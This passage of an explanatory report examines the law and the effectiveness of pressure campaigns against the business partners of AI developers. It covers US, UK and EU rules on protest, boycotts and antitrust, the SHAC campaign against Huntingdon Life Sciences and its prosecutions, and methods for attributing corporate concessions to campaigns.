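This protection may not cover a protest about what Microsoft sells to a foreign army, or about how OpenAI tests a model, because it has little connection to the employees' own jobs. Workers have a better argument if they object to tasks they would have to do themselves, or to rules that stop them discussing their work.

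Employees can also lose legal protection because of how they protest. In 1939 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of strikers who had occupied a factory, even though their employer had broken labour law. That ruling helps Google and Microsoft defend their dismissals of employees who occupied offices, but not the dismissal of a colleague who only stood outside and watched. In 1953 the Court also upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute.

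Reporting a danger to the authorities can be safer than protesting. California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report certain catastrophic risks. It doesn't cover an engineer at a cloud company that doesn't train advanced models, and it wouldn't protect a sit-in.

### Companies acting together

A company acting alone can normally choose whom it does business with. Competitors who agree to refuse the same customer may break the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, even if they mean well. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers cited Claiborne, but the Court rejected the comparison because they stood to profit from their boycott.

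Cloud providers that agreed to deny Anthropic capacity would have a similar problem, because their own models might gain customers and a safety reason would look like an excuse.

Campaigners can accidentally create an illegal agreement between companies. They can legally send three cloud companies the same demand and publish each answer, because each company can still decide for itself. But if they privately assure Microsoft that Amazon will sign once Microsoft does, they may be helping competitors coordinate. The Citigroup executive who offered to call other banks about their lending rules took a similar risk, though an agreement on environmental standards is easier to defend than an agreement not to serve a named customer.

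Companies have more freedom to lobby together than to make agreements among themselves. Railroads once ran a joint publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. In a ruling it later discussed in Claiborne, the U.S. Supreme Court held that this didn't break competition law, even though the railroads wanted to damage a competitor. Cloud providers could therefore jointly ask Congress to require a safety clause that they might not be free to agree among themselves.

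A lawsuit can end a joint effort even if its legal claims are weak. In August 2024 Elon Musk's company X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several of its members, alleging an illegal advertising boycott. Within days the federation closed the programme at the centre of the lawsuit, saying the allegations had drained its resources.

### The main differences in Britain and the European Union

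British and EU courts also protect speech and protest, but they weigh these rights against other interests more readily than American courts do. In an English defamation case, a speaker who defends a statement as true must prove that it is. However, a company can sue only if the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss.

The EU adopted rules in 2024 against abusive lawsuits over public participation, and member states had until May 2026 to put them into national law. The rules let courts dismiss clearly unfounded cross-border claims early. Greenpeace International has used them to sue Energy Transfer in the Netherlands. Britain has comparable protection only for speech about economic crime.

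British unions lose their legal immunity if they call secondary strikes. Some EU countries are much more permissive. In Sweden, dockworkers and postal workers have lawfully refused to handle Tesla's goods and mail since late 2023 to support mechanics who want a collective agreement. That dispute is about pay and conditions, so it doesn't show that a Swedish union could lawfully strike over AI safety.

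Employees in most of Europe can challenge a dismissal that lacks a valid reason, though often only after a qualifying period. Employees who protest therefore have more protection than most American workers, but an employer can still discipline them for occupying an office. European competition law on joint refusals to deal is broadly similar to American law.

Blackmail law differs more between England and the United States. In England, a person can commit blackmail by making an unjustified demand with threats in order to cause someone else a loss. At the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works hearing *Eco-terrorism Specifically Examining Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty ("SHAC")* (2005), a US Justice Department official said that federal extortion law required the offender to actually obtain property. This is partly why the two countries prosecuted the SHAC campaign under different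 laws.

### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Huntingdon Life Sciences tested drugs, pesticides and other products on animals for the companies that made them. In the late 1990s, British television showed undercover footage of animal abuse in one of Huntingdon's laboratories. Activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) in November 1999 to close the company, and soon also began targeting its shareholders, suppliers and customers.

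Much of the campaign against Huntingdon was ordinary protest, but some activists committed serious crimes. Three masked attackers beat the company's managing director outside his home. Vandals damaged the homes of people whose employers merely insured or financed the company, and some of those people received threats that mentioned their children. In 2003 bombs went off at two American companies that activists had linked to Huntingdon.

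The pressure drove away many of the businesses that Huntingdon relied on.

| Who withdrew | What they had provided | What Huntingdon did next |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Bank of Scotland and its subsidiary NatWest, by 2001 | Loans and banking | Borrowed from American backers, then banked through the British government |
| Merrill Lynch, Charles Schwab, Goldman Sachs and others | A ready market in its shares | Relied on a small firm in Oklahoma |
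| Marsh, December 2002 | Insurance broking | Bought insurance from the British government |
| New York Stock Exchange, which postponed a listing in September 2005 | A larger market for its shares | Later listed on a related electronic exchange |

Royal Bank of Scotland left Huntingdon close to bankruptcy. Progress Educational Trust reported that, after the government intervened, the bank wrote off £11 million of debt and regulators allowed the new American backers to remain anonymous.

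No commercial bank would then handle Huntingdon's everyday payments. According to Hansard (2001), the official record of the British Parliament, the trade department let Huntingdon use the department's own accounts at the Bank of England. Huntingdon was never the bank's customer. Morris (2001) reported in *Animal activists rule out attacks on Bank of England over Huntingdon* that Huntingdon's share price rose by nearly 120% on the news.

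A SHAC spokesman told Morris that the group targeted Huntingdon's customers and people who gave Huntingdon money, and had never targeted a bank for ordinary banking. But by early 2002 SHAC was targeting Marsh, the insurance broker. Insurance Times reported that Marsh's British chairman left the board of the English National Ballet after activists disrupted a performance of *The Nutcracker*.

The government stepped in again when Marsh withdrew. In Hansard (2002), the trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, said her department would insure Huntingdon worldwide from its own resources, because harm to the company would damage British medical research. In Hansard (2003), she said Huntingdon was repaying the full cost of both services. The state still took on the risk of large insurance claims.

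An FBI official told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works in October 2005 that well over 100 companies had cut ties with Huntingdon, including Aetna, Citibank, Deloitte and Merck. Huntingdon's American parent had hoped to join the New York Stock Exchange the month before, but the exchange postponed the listing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Delays Listing for Target of Activists*. The parent's lawyer told senators that its shares fell from $17.50 to about $10 over the following weeks, reducing its market value by roughly $100 million.

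The FBI official thought companies gave in because they feared for their staff and families, and because losing one client cost them little. Nobody can tell how many partners would have left if the protests had all been peaceful, so the case is poor evidence for what a lawful campaign can achieve. SHAC also failed in its main aim. Huntingdon was still in business when the campaign ended in 2014, and its revenue had roughly doubled between 1999 and 2009.

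### What the American courts punished

Federal prosecutors charged SHAC's American branch and six activists with conspiring to violate the Animal Enterprise Protection Act. The law made it a crime to deliberately damage the property of a business that used animals, with the aim of physically disrupting that business. Some of the activists also faced stalking and harassment charges. A jury convicted all the defendants in March 2006. The six went to prison for one to six years, and the organisation received five years' probation.

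In *United States of America v. Darius Fullmer* (2009), the majority at the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the convictions but found that the First Amendment protected much of what SHAC had published. The group was free to report illegal acts that had already happened, organise demonstrations outside people's homes within the limits of court injunctions, and praise violence in general terms.

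SHAC lost the protection when it told supporters to join an unlawful attack on a company's computers at a set time, because the message was likely to produce immediate lawbreaking. It also lost protection when activists used earlier attacks to frighten the next target, which the judges considered a genuine threat in context. Publishing employees' personal details counted further against the activists, because readers had good reason to expect harassment to follow.

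SHAC's website usually said that the group had nothing to do with illegal acts. This disclaimer didn't protect the defendants, partly because the protests against a company stopped once they had written confirmation that it had dropped Huntingdon. The judges took this as strong evidence that the defendants controlled the whole campaign.

Joshua Harper's conviction is the most worrying for peaceful campaigners. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit said that his own conduct wasn't illegal and that punishing him only for his speeches would be unconstitutional. It still upheld his conspiracy conviction because of his involvement with the others. Having only made speeches is not a defense for someone who knowingly helps a group coordinate crimes.

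One judge thought the animal-enterprise law didn't apply because he saw no evidence that the defendants had agreed to physically disrupt Huntingdon itself, as opposed to its business partners (FindLaw, *A First Amendment Challenge to Animal Activists Convictions*).

British courts jailed 13 SHAC members in 2009 and 2010, for terms of 15 months to 11 years. The charges included conspiracy to blackmail Huntingdon's suppliers.

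### Laws that cover only animal enterprises

Both countries also passed laws to curb pressure on companies' partners. The Washington Times (2006) reported that the existing American law didn't cover intimidation that could cripple a company financially without physically disrupting it. The American Civil Liberties Union warned that the proposed replacement would deter lawful protest.

Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act later that year. It covers property damage and serious threats against people or companies connected with an animal enterprise, but excludes lawful boycotts. It wouldn't apply to a campaign against a bank or cloud provider over its work for an AI developer.

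Britain's version, in the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005, makes it a crime to use certain unlawful acts or threats to make a company stop doing business with an animal-research organisation. The act also lets ministers extend these offences to protect other organisations that face a similar series of attacks. A violent campaign against AI developers' suppliers could therefore lead to new restrictions without a new act of Parliament. Ordinary laws on threats, computer attacks and criminal damage already apply.

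### How targets respond

NBC News reported in 2025 that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit in which Musk objected to its move away from nonprofit control. A subpoena can order someone outside a lawsuit to hand over documents, and American lawyers can usually issue one without a judge's approval.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the search for ties to competitors by noting that Encode had supported Musk's side in court. Encode and The Midas Project denied that Musk funded them. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home with a subpoena that also demanded his private messages about SB 53, which Encode then supported. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

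OpenAI's question about funding was reasonable, because hidden support from a competitor would have been relevant to Musk's lawsuit. Its demand for messages about SB 53 is much harder to connect with the lawsuit, and it could deter people from talking to a small nonprofit.

A group that receives a subpoena can object to it or ask a judge to narrow it. Calvin said Encode refused to hand over its private messages and that OpenAI didn't reply. American groups may also be able to protect their membership lists, since the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the NAACP's in 1958. But responding to a subpoena still takes lawyers and time. A group that destroys relevant records can get into far worse trouble than one that objects.

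Companies can also ask a court for an injunction, an order that limits where or how people protest. The trial judge in Claiborne went far beyond stopping violence and banned even "persuading" customers to stay away. Narrower orders are common, and people who break one can be fined or jailed even if their protest would otherwise have been legal.

A company can prove trespass more easily than defamation or interference because it doesn't have to show that anyone said anything false. Police arrested protesters on Microsoft's campus near Seattle, and the activists who broke into its Amsterdam building site would struggle to claim they had permission to be there. But a company that fires or sues peaceful critics may give the campaign more publicity than its original demand did.

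### Questions before each step

| Step | A campaigner should ask | A partner's lawyer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing an accusation | What evidence supports each factual claim? | Is it false, and would a correction work better than a lawsuit? |
| Asking to end a contract | Can the partner leave without breaking it? | What would we owe if we left? |
| Organising a protest | Who owns the site, and does an injunction apply? | Which acts are unlawful, and who committed them? |
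| Involving employees | Do they know they could lose their jobs? | Does labour law protect this protest? |
| Working with a union | Does it have a dispute with this employer? | Has it threatened a strike, or only spoken to the public? |
| Approaching several companies | Are we passing private plans between competitors? | Can we prove that we decided alone? |
| Accepting a donation | Does the donor compete with the target? | Do we have evidence of a competitor's involvement? |
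| Receiving or sending a subpoena | Have we kept every relevant record and called a lawyer? | Does each request relate to the lawsuit? |

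## Telling whether a campaign worked

A campaign can stay within the law and attract millions of supporters without changing anything, and it can also get what it asked for because of events that would have happened without it. Campaigners and their funders need to know whether a campaign made a difference before they repeat its tactics, as do partners deciding how seriously to take the next list of demands.

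### Five tests

1. Did the partner change anything? Compare what it has done with the written demand, and count a promise only as a promise until somebody has checked it.
2. Did the developer change anything? Look for a difference in its models, its testing or its contracts. A partner can give campaigners everything they asked for without affecting the developer.
3. Does the timing fit? Find out when the partner made its decision, which may be long before the announcement, and compare that date with the campaign's.
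4. What else could have caused the change? List press investigations, regulators, lawsuits, costs and the partner's own plans.
5. Did the change last? Check again after six months and after a year, and find out where any refused business went, because displacement can undo a real concession.

Even the first test can be hard to apply. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011), a study of American boycotts, describes a Christian group that boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television programmes the group considered immoral. After two months the company bought expensive newspaper advertisements supporting "traditional American values on television". The advertisements alone would not meet a demand to stop sponsoring the programmes.

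The timing of a company's decision can hide a campaign's influence or exaggerate it. A company that expects a campaign may give in before it starts, as Lowe's did over old-growth wood before anyone had advertised against it. A company may also announce a change a week after a protest that its managers had already been working on for a year.

The best way to check whether something other than the campaign caused a change is to look at similar companies that no campaign has targeted. Suppose campaigners ask Microsoft for a safety clause and Microsoft adopts one. If Amazon and Oracle adopt the same clause that month without being targeted, a regulator or an insurer is a more likely cause than the campaign. This comparison can understate the campaign's effect, though, because Amazon may have acted to avoid becoming the next target.

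### How often boycotts win something

The most useful figures come from consumer boycotts. Brayden King, who teaches management at Northwestern University, searched five national American newspapers from 1990 to 2005 for boycotts of listed companies and found 133, with 189 targets in total. *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), a summary from King's own business school, Kellogg, reports that about 25% won a concession.

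A few of these boycotts resembled partner campaigns. In 1996 the National Organization for Women and the Rainbow Coalition, a civil-rights group, boycotted Mitsubishi after learning that it had tolerated sexual harassment, and also boycotted Chrysler, which had an alliance with Mitsubishi. But most of the boycotts King describes concerned the target's own conduct, so only one company had to change. In a partner campaign, the partner has to act and then the developer has to respond. These rates are guesses, but if partners gave in to a quarter of campaigns and developers then changed in half of those cases, one campaign in eight would reach its goal.

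Press coverage seems to matter more than the number of people who stop buying. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) found that companies were most likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently fallen. In an interview for Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, he called media attention the best predictor of success, ahead of petition signatures, and said a typical boycott has little effect on sales.

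This doesn't prove that coverage causes concessions. A serious scandal attracts reporters and also gives the company its own reasons to change. Reporters may also prefer to cover campaigns that already look likely to win.

Few campaigns get much coverage. King counted an average of 0.6 further articles per target across all five newspapers in the six months after the first announcement, and no target had more than six. But companies near the top of *Fortune*'s list of admired companies attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as companies not on it. That favours campaigns against well-known partners over those against obscure chip suppliers.

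King's figures are also old. By 2017 he was wondering whether the growing number of boycotts had made each one less effective, and he suggested that companies might do better to wait for media attention to fade. If he was right, the 25% figure is too high for 2026.

### What a fall in the share price shows

Campaigners sometimes point to a falling share price as evidence of damage. To test this, King used 239 days of earlier prices to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market. He then compared the shares' actual change over two days, starting on the day the boycott was announced, with the change expected from the market's movement. He left out cases where the company had other important news, such as an earnings report.

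On average, the shares fell by about half a percentage point more than expected. They fell by about another 0.7% for each later day of national coverage, according to the Kellogg School.

For a company worth $1 trillion, a half-percent drop is $5 billion, but a campaign against Microsoft shouldn't claim to have caused a loss that large. The results for individual companies varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, so an average effect would be too small to detect in any one company's share price. A two-day measurement also can't show whether the price recovered the following week.

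Protests have a similar effect. King and the sociologist Sarah Soule had earlier examined 342 protests against listed American companies between 1962 and 1990. Over the 26 days around a protest, shares fell by an average of 1.03% more than expected. The average was only 0.40% when King and Soule left out companies that had other major news in that period, so other news may have caused much of the apparent damage.

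Shares also fell further when protesters complained about the treatment of workers or consumers, the people a company needs to make and sell things. Investors may worry less about a complaint that a cloud provider's customer skipped a safety test.

### What became of the egg promises

Animal-welfare groups have checked companies' promises for years, and their results show how much a success rate depends on what is counted. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of these groups, publishes an annual report on promises to stop using eggs from caged hens. In the August 2025 results, companies had kept 92% of the promises due by the end of 2024, up from 89% in the previous report (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*).

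The 92% fulfillment rate covers only 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. More than 2,750 companies have made cage-free egg commitments, according to a 2026 press release carried in KOTA Radio's *Open Wing Alliance Applauds Lagardère Travel Retail's 100% Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment*, so the rate describes fewer than half of them.

Many of the others had a deadline in 2025. Open Wing Alliance's *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled*, the announcement of the previous year's report, indicates that almost 40% of all the promises were due that year. The Humane League's *Did These Companies Keep Their Promises?* (2026) reviews American food manufacturers after the deadline. Most had kept their promises, but some had removed their policies and others had stopped reporting. Sustainable Food Business' *US Food Manufacturers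 Abandoning Cage-Free Commitments* names HP Hood and Land O'Lakes among those that removed theirs, while Campbell's finished switching to cage-free eggs in 2025.

Counting companies can also hide how many animals benefit. When Betts (2025) announced the result in a forum post, *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*, a reader pointed out that the rate would overstate progress if the companies that used the most eggs were falling behind, and suggested counting hens instead. In the United States, 45.7% of laying hens were cage-free by August 2025.

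Campaigners can't take credit for all of those hens. Ten states have banned the production or sale of eggs from caged hens, so a company that sells in those states would have had to switch some of its eggs to cage-free even without a campaign. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that a rise in promises doesn't prove that pressure on companies caused it, and gives legislation as another possible explanation.

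An evaluator can also give up too early. According to a reply under *89% of cage-free egg commitments with deadlines of 2023*, the fulfilment rate for promises due by 2023 later rose from 89% to 93% as late companies caught up. Faunalytics found that companies take about six and a half years on average to fulfil a promise. That delay may be acceptable for hen housing, but an AI developer could release many new models in that time. An AI campaign should therefore ask for a change that takes effect with the next contract or model, so that an evaluator also knows when to check.

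### Campaigns that nobody counts

Campaigners choose targets they think they can beat. Baron and Diermeier's model predicts this, and King and Soule found that protesters tended to pick large companies that were performing poorly. A struggling company may be about to change its practices anyway, perhaps under new management. The success rate against such companies is therefore weak evidence of how well the same tactic would work against a partner as strong as Nvidia.

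Newspapers then choose which campaigns to report. King acknowledges that his data omit boycotts without national coverage, and regards them as less interesting for his theory. Someone planning a campaign can't ignore them, because their own campaign may get no coverage either. Suppose that for every 100 reported boycotts, 25 of which succeed, another 300 get no coverage and all fail. The real success rate would be 25 out of 400, or about 6%.

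Unreported concessions would raise that figure. A company that agrees after a private letter gives reporters nothing to write about, and it may ask the campaigners to keep the agreement confidential. If 30 of those 300 unreported boycotts had won something, the rate would be 55 out of 400, or about 14%. Nobody knows how many boycotts go unreported or how many of those win something. Apple's refusal to approve Grok's updates, for instance, stayed secret for about three months.

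Funders could reduce the problem by asking each group to record every campaign's target, demand and start date before the campaign goes public, and then to report on every campaign it recorded. The Midas Project did something close to this when it told potential funders about its weak result against Cognition.

### Five cases compared

The last row of the table gives the level of confidence that the result would have been smaller, later or absent without the campaign. "High" means above 75%, "moderate" 40% to 75%, "low" 10% to 40% and "very low" under 10%. These levels are judgements based on public evidence.

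| Test | Unit 8200 and Microsoft | Grok in the app stores | Disney and Sora | QuitGPT | Amazon's site in Loudoun County |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the partner change anything? | Yes, it cut off some services | Apple did. Nothing is known about Google | The deal ended, but through OpenAI's decision | Some customers left, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many | Yes, it gave up building data centres there |
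| Did the developer change anything? | The target was a military customer, not a developer | Yes, xAI restricted Grok's image editing | OpenAI closed Sora | OpenAI promised new contract wording but kept the deal | No sign of it |
| Does the timing fit? | Better with the Guardian's report than with the protests | Unclear, because Apple's first message has no public date | Poorly, since the deal ended three months after the criticism | Yes, but staff objected at the same time | Yes, Amazon withdrew after residents objected |
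| What else could have caused it? | The press, investors, European law | Regulators, senators, the press | OpenAI wanted fewer products | Employees and customers who had never heard of QuitGPT | A dispute with the county over zoning |
| Did it last? | The data reportedly moved elsewhere | In Grok's own app, but another app on xAI's model still failed a test | Yes, but for reasons unrelated to the criticism | ChatGPT's audience hardly changed | The promise is permanent, but Amazon can build elsewhere |
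| Confidence that the campaign made a difference | Moderate | Low | Very low | Low | High |

The low rating for Grok applies to the advocacy groups. Apple's refusals changed the product, but if Apple contacted xAI before the groups wrote their letter, the groups can claim at most to have made Apple firmer.

That campaign was a success for a funder who wanted less construction in Loudoun, but there is no evidence that it made AI safer.

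Existing documents could change most of these ratings. Microsoft's internal messages from August 2025 would show how often its executives discussed the protests, and OpenAI's subscription records would show how many people cancelled in the week of its Pentagon deal.

### An attribution worked in numbers

Suppose a nonprofit publicly asks a cloud provider to publish its safety terms for developers, and the provider does so five weeks later. The calculation below illustrates how to estimate the probability that the campaign caused this. Every number in it except the 25% success rate is a guess, so the result is not an estimate of any real campaign's effect.

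At King's rate, 250 out of 1,000 campaigns like this one would end in a concession. If companies would have made the same change without a campaign in 10% of the 1,000 cases, then 100 of the 250 concessions would have happened anyway and the campaigns caused the other 150. So before we look at the details of this campaign, the chance that it caused the change is 150 out of 250, or 60%.

Timing is the next piece of evidence. Suppose 60% of the concessions that campaigns cause come within six weeks, compared with 30% of the others. That leaves 90 quick concessions that a campaign caused and 30 that it didn't, so the estimate rises to 90 out of 120, or 75%.

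The provider credits "customer feedback" in its announcement and doesn't mention the nonprofit. This is only weak evidence that the campaign wasn't the cause, because companies have good reasons not to encourage campaigners. Suppose companies don't mention the campaign in 70% of the cases where it was the cause and 90% of the cases where it wasn't. The numbers then fall to 63 and 27, and the estimate falls to 70%.

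The next table repeats the calculation with a different base rate in each row.

| Companies that would have changed anyway | Starting estimate | After the timing | After the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 96% | 95% |
| 10% | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 28% |

Together, the timing and the stated reason change the estimate by no more than ten percentage points in any row. Varying the base rate moves the estimate from 95% to 28%, and nobody has measured that rate for cloud providers. An honest report on this campaign would give the whole range and explain which base rate the writer finds most plausible. That base rate should probably be on the high side, because campaigners tend to pick companies that are already close to agreeing.

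The estimate would be lower still if a newspaper investigation had appeared just before the campaign, as the Guardian's did before Microsoft acted, because more companies would have changed anyway. A quick change would also no longer be evidence that the campaign worked, since an embarrassing article can prompt one too. With a base rate of 20% and no adjustment for timing, the estimate falls to 16%.

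Better evidence could move the estimate much more. An internal email showing that the provider had approved the change before the campaign began would bring it close to zero, unless the provider already knew the campaign was coming. An email in which executives agreed to publish the terms to stop the protests would bring it close to 100%. An evaluator with a spare week should therefore use it to interview former employees and read court records, and estimate the percentages afterwards.

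### Signs of a false success

- The campaign counts pledges as cancellations. QuitGPT's totals mixed the two. The useful figure is the number of paying customers who left, minus any who joined in response. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* describes "buycotts", in which a company's supporters answer a boycott by buying more.
- The partner leaves after the product has already begun to close, and so gives up nothing to please its critics. The end of Disney's deal over Sora is an example.
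- A company changes a rule but doesn't enforce it. Campaigners can check a rule such as Apple's ban on nonconsensual intimate images by testing the apps again a few months later.
- The partner does something admirable that nobody asked for. American companies that faced boycotts between 1990 and 2005 issued an average of 3.4 press releases about their good works in the following six months, up from 2.4 in the six months before. None of the later releases mentioned the boycott.
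- Several groups claim the same concession, as two animal-welfare charities did with the food-service contractors' cage-free promises. A funder who added their lists together would count those promises twice.
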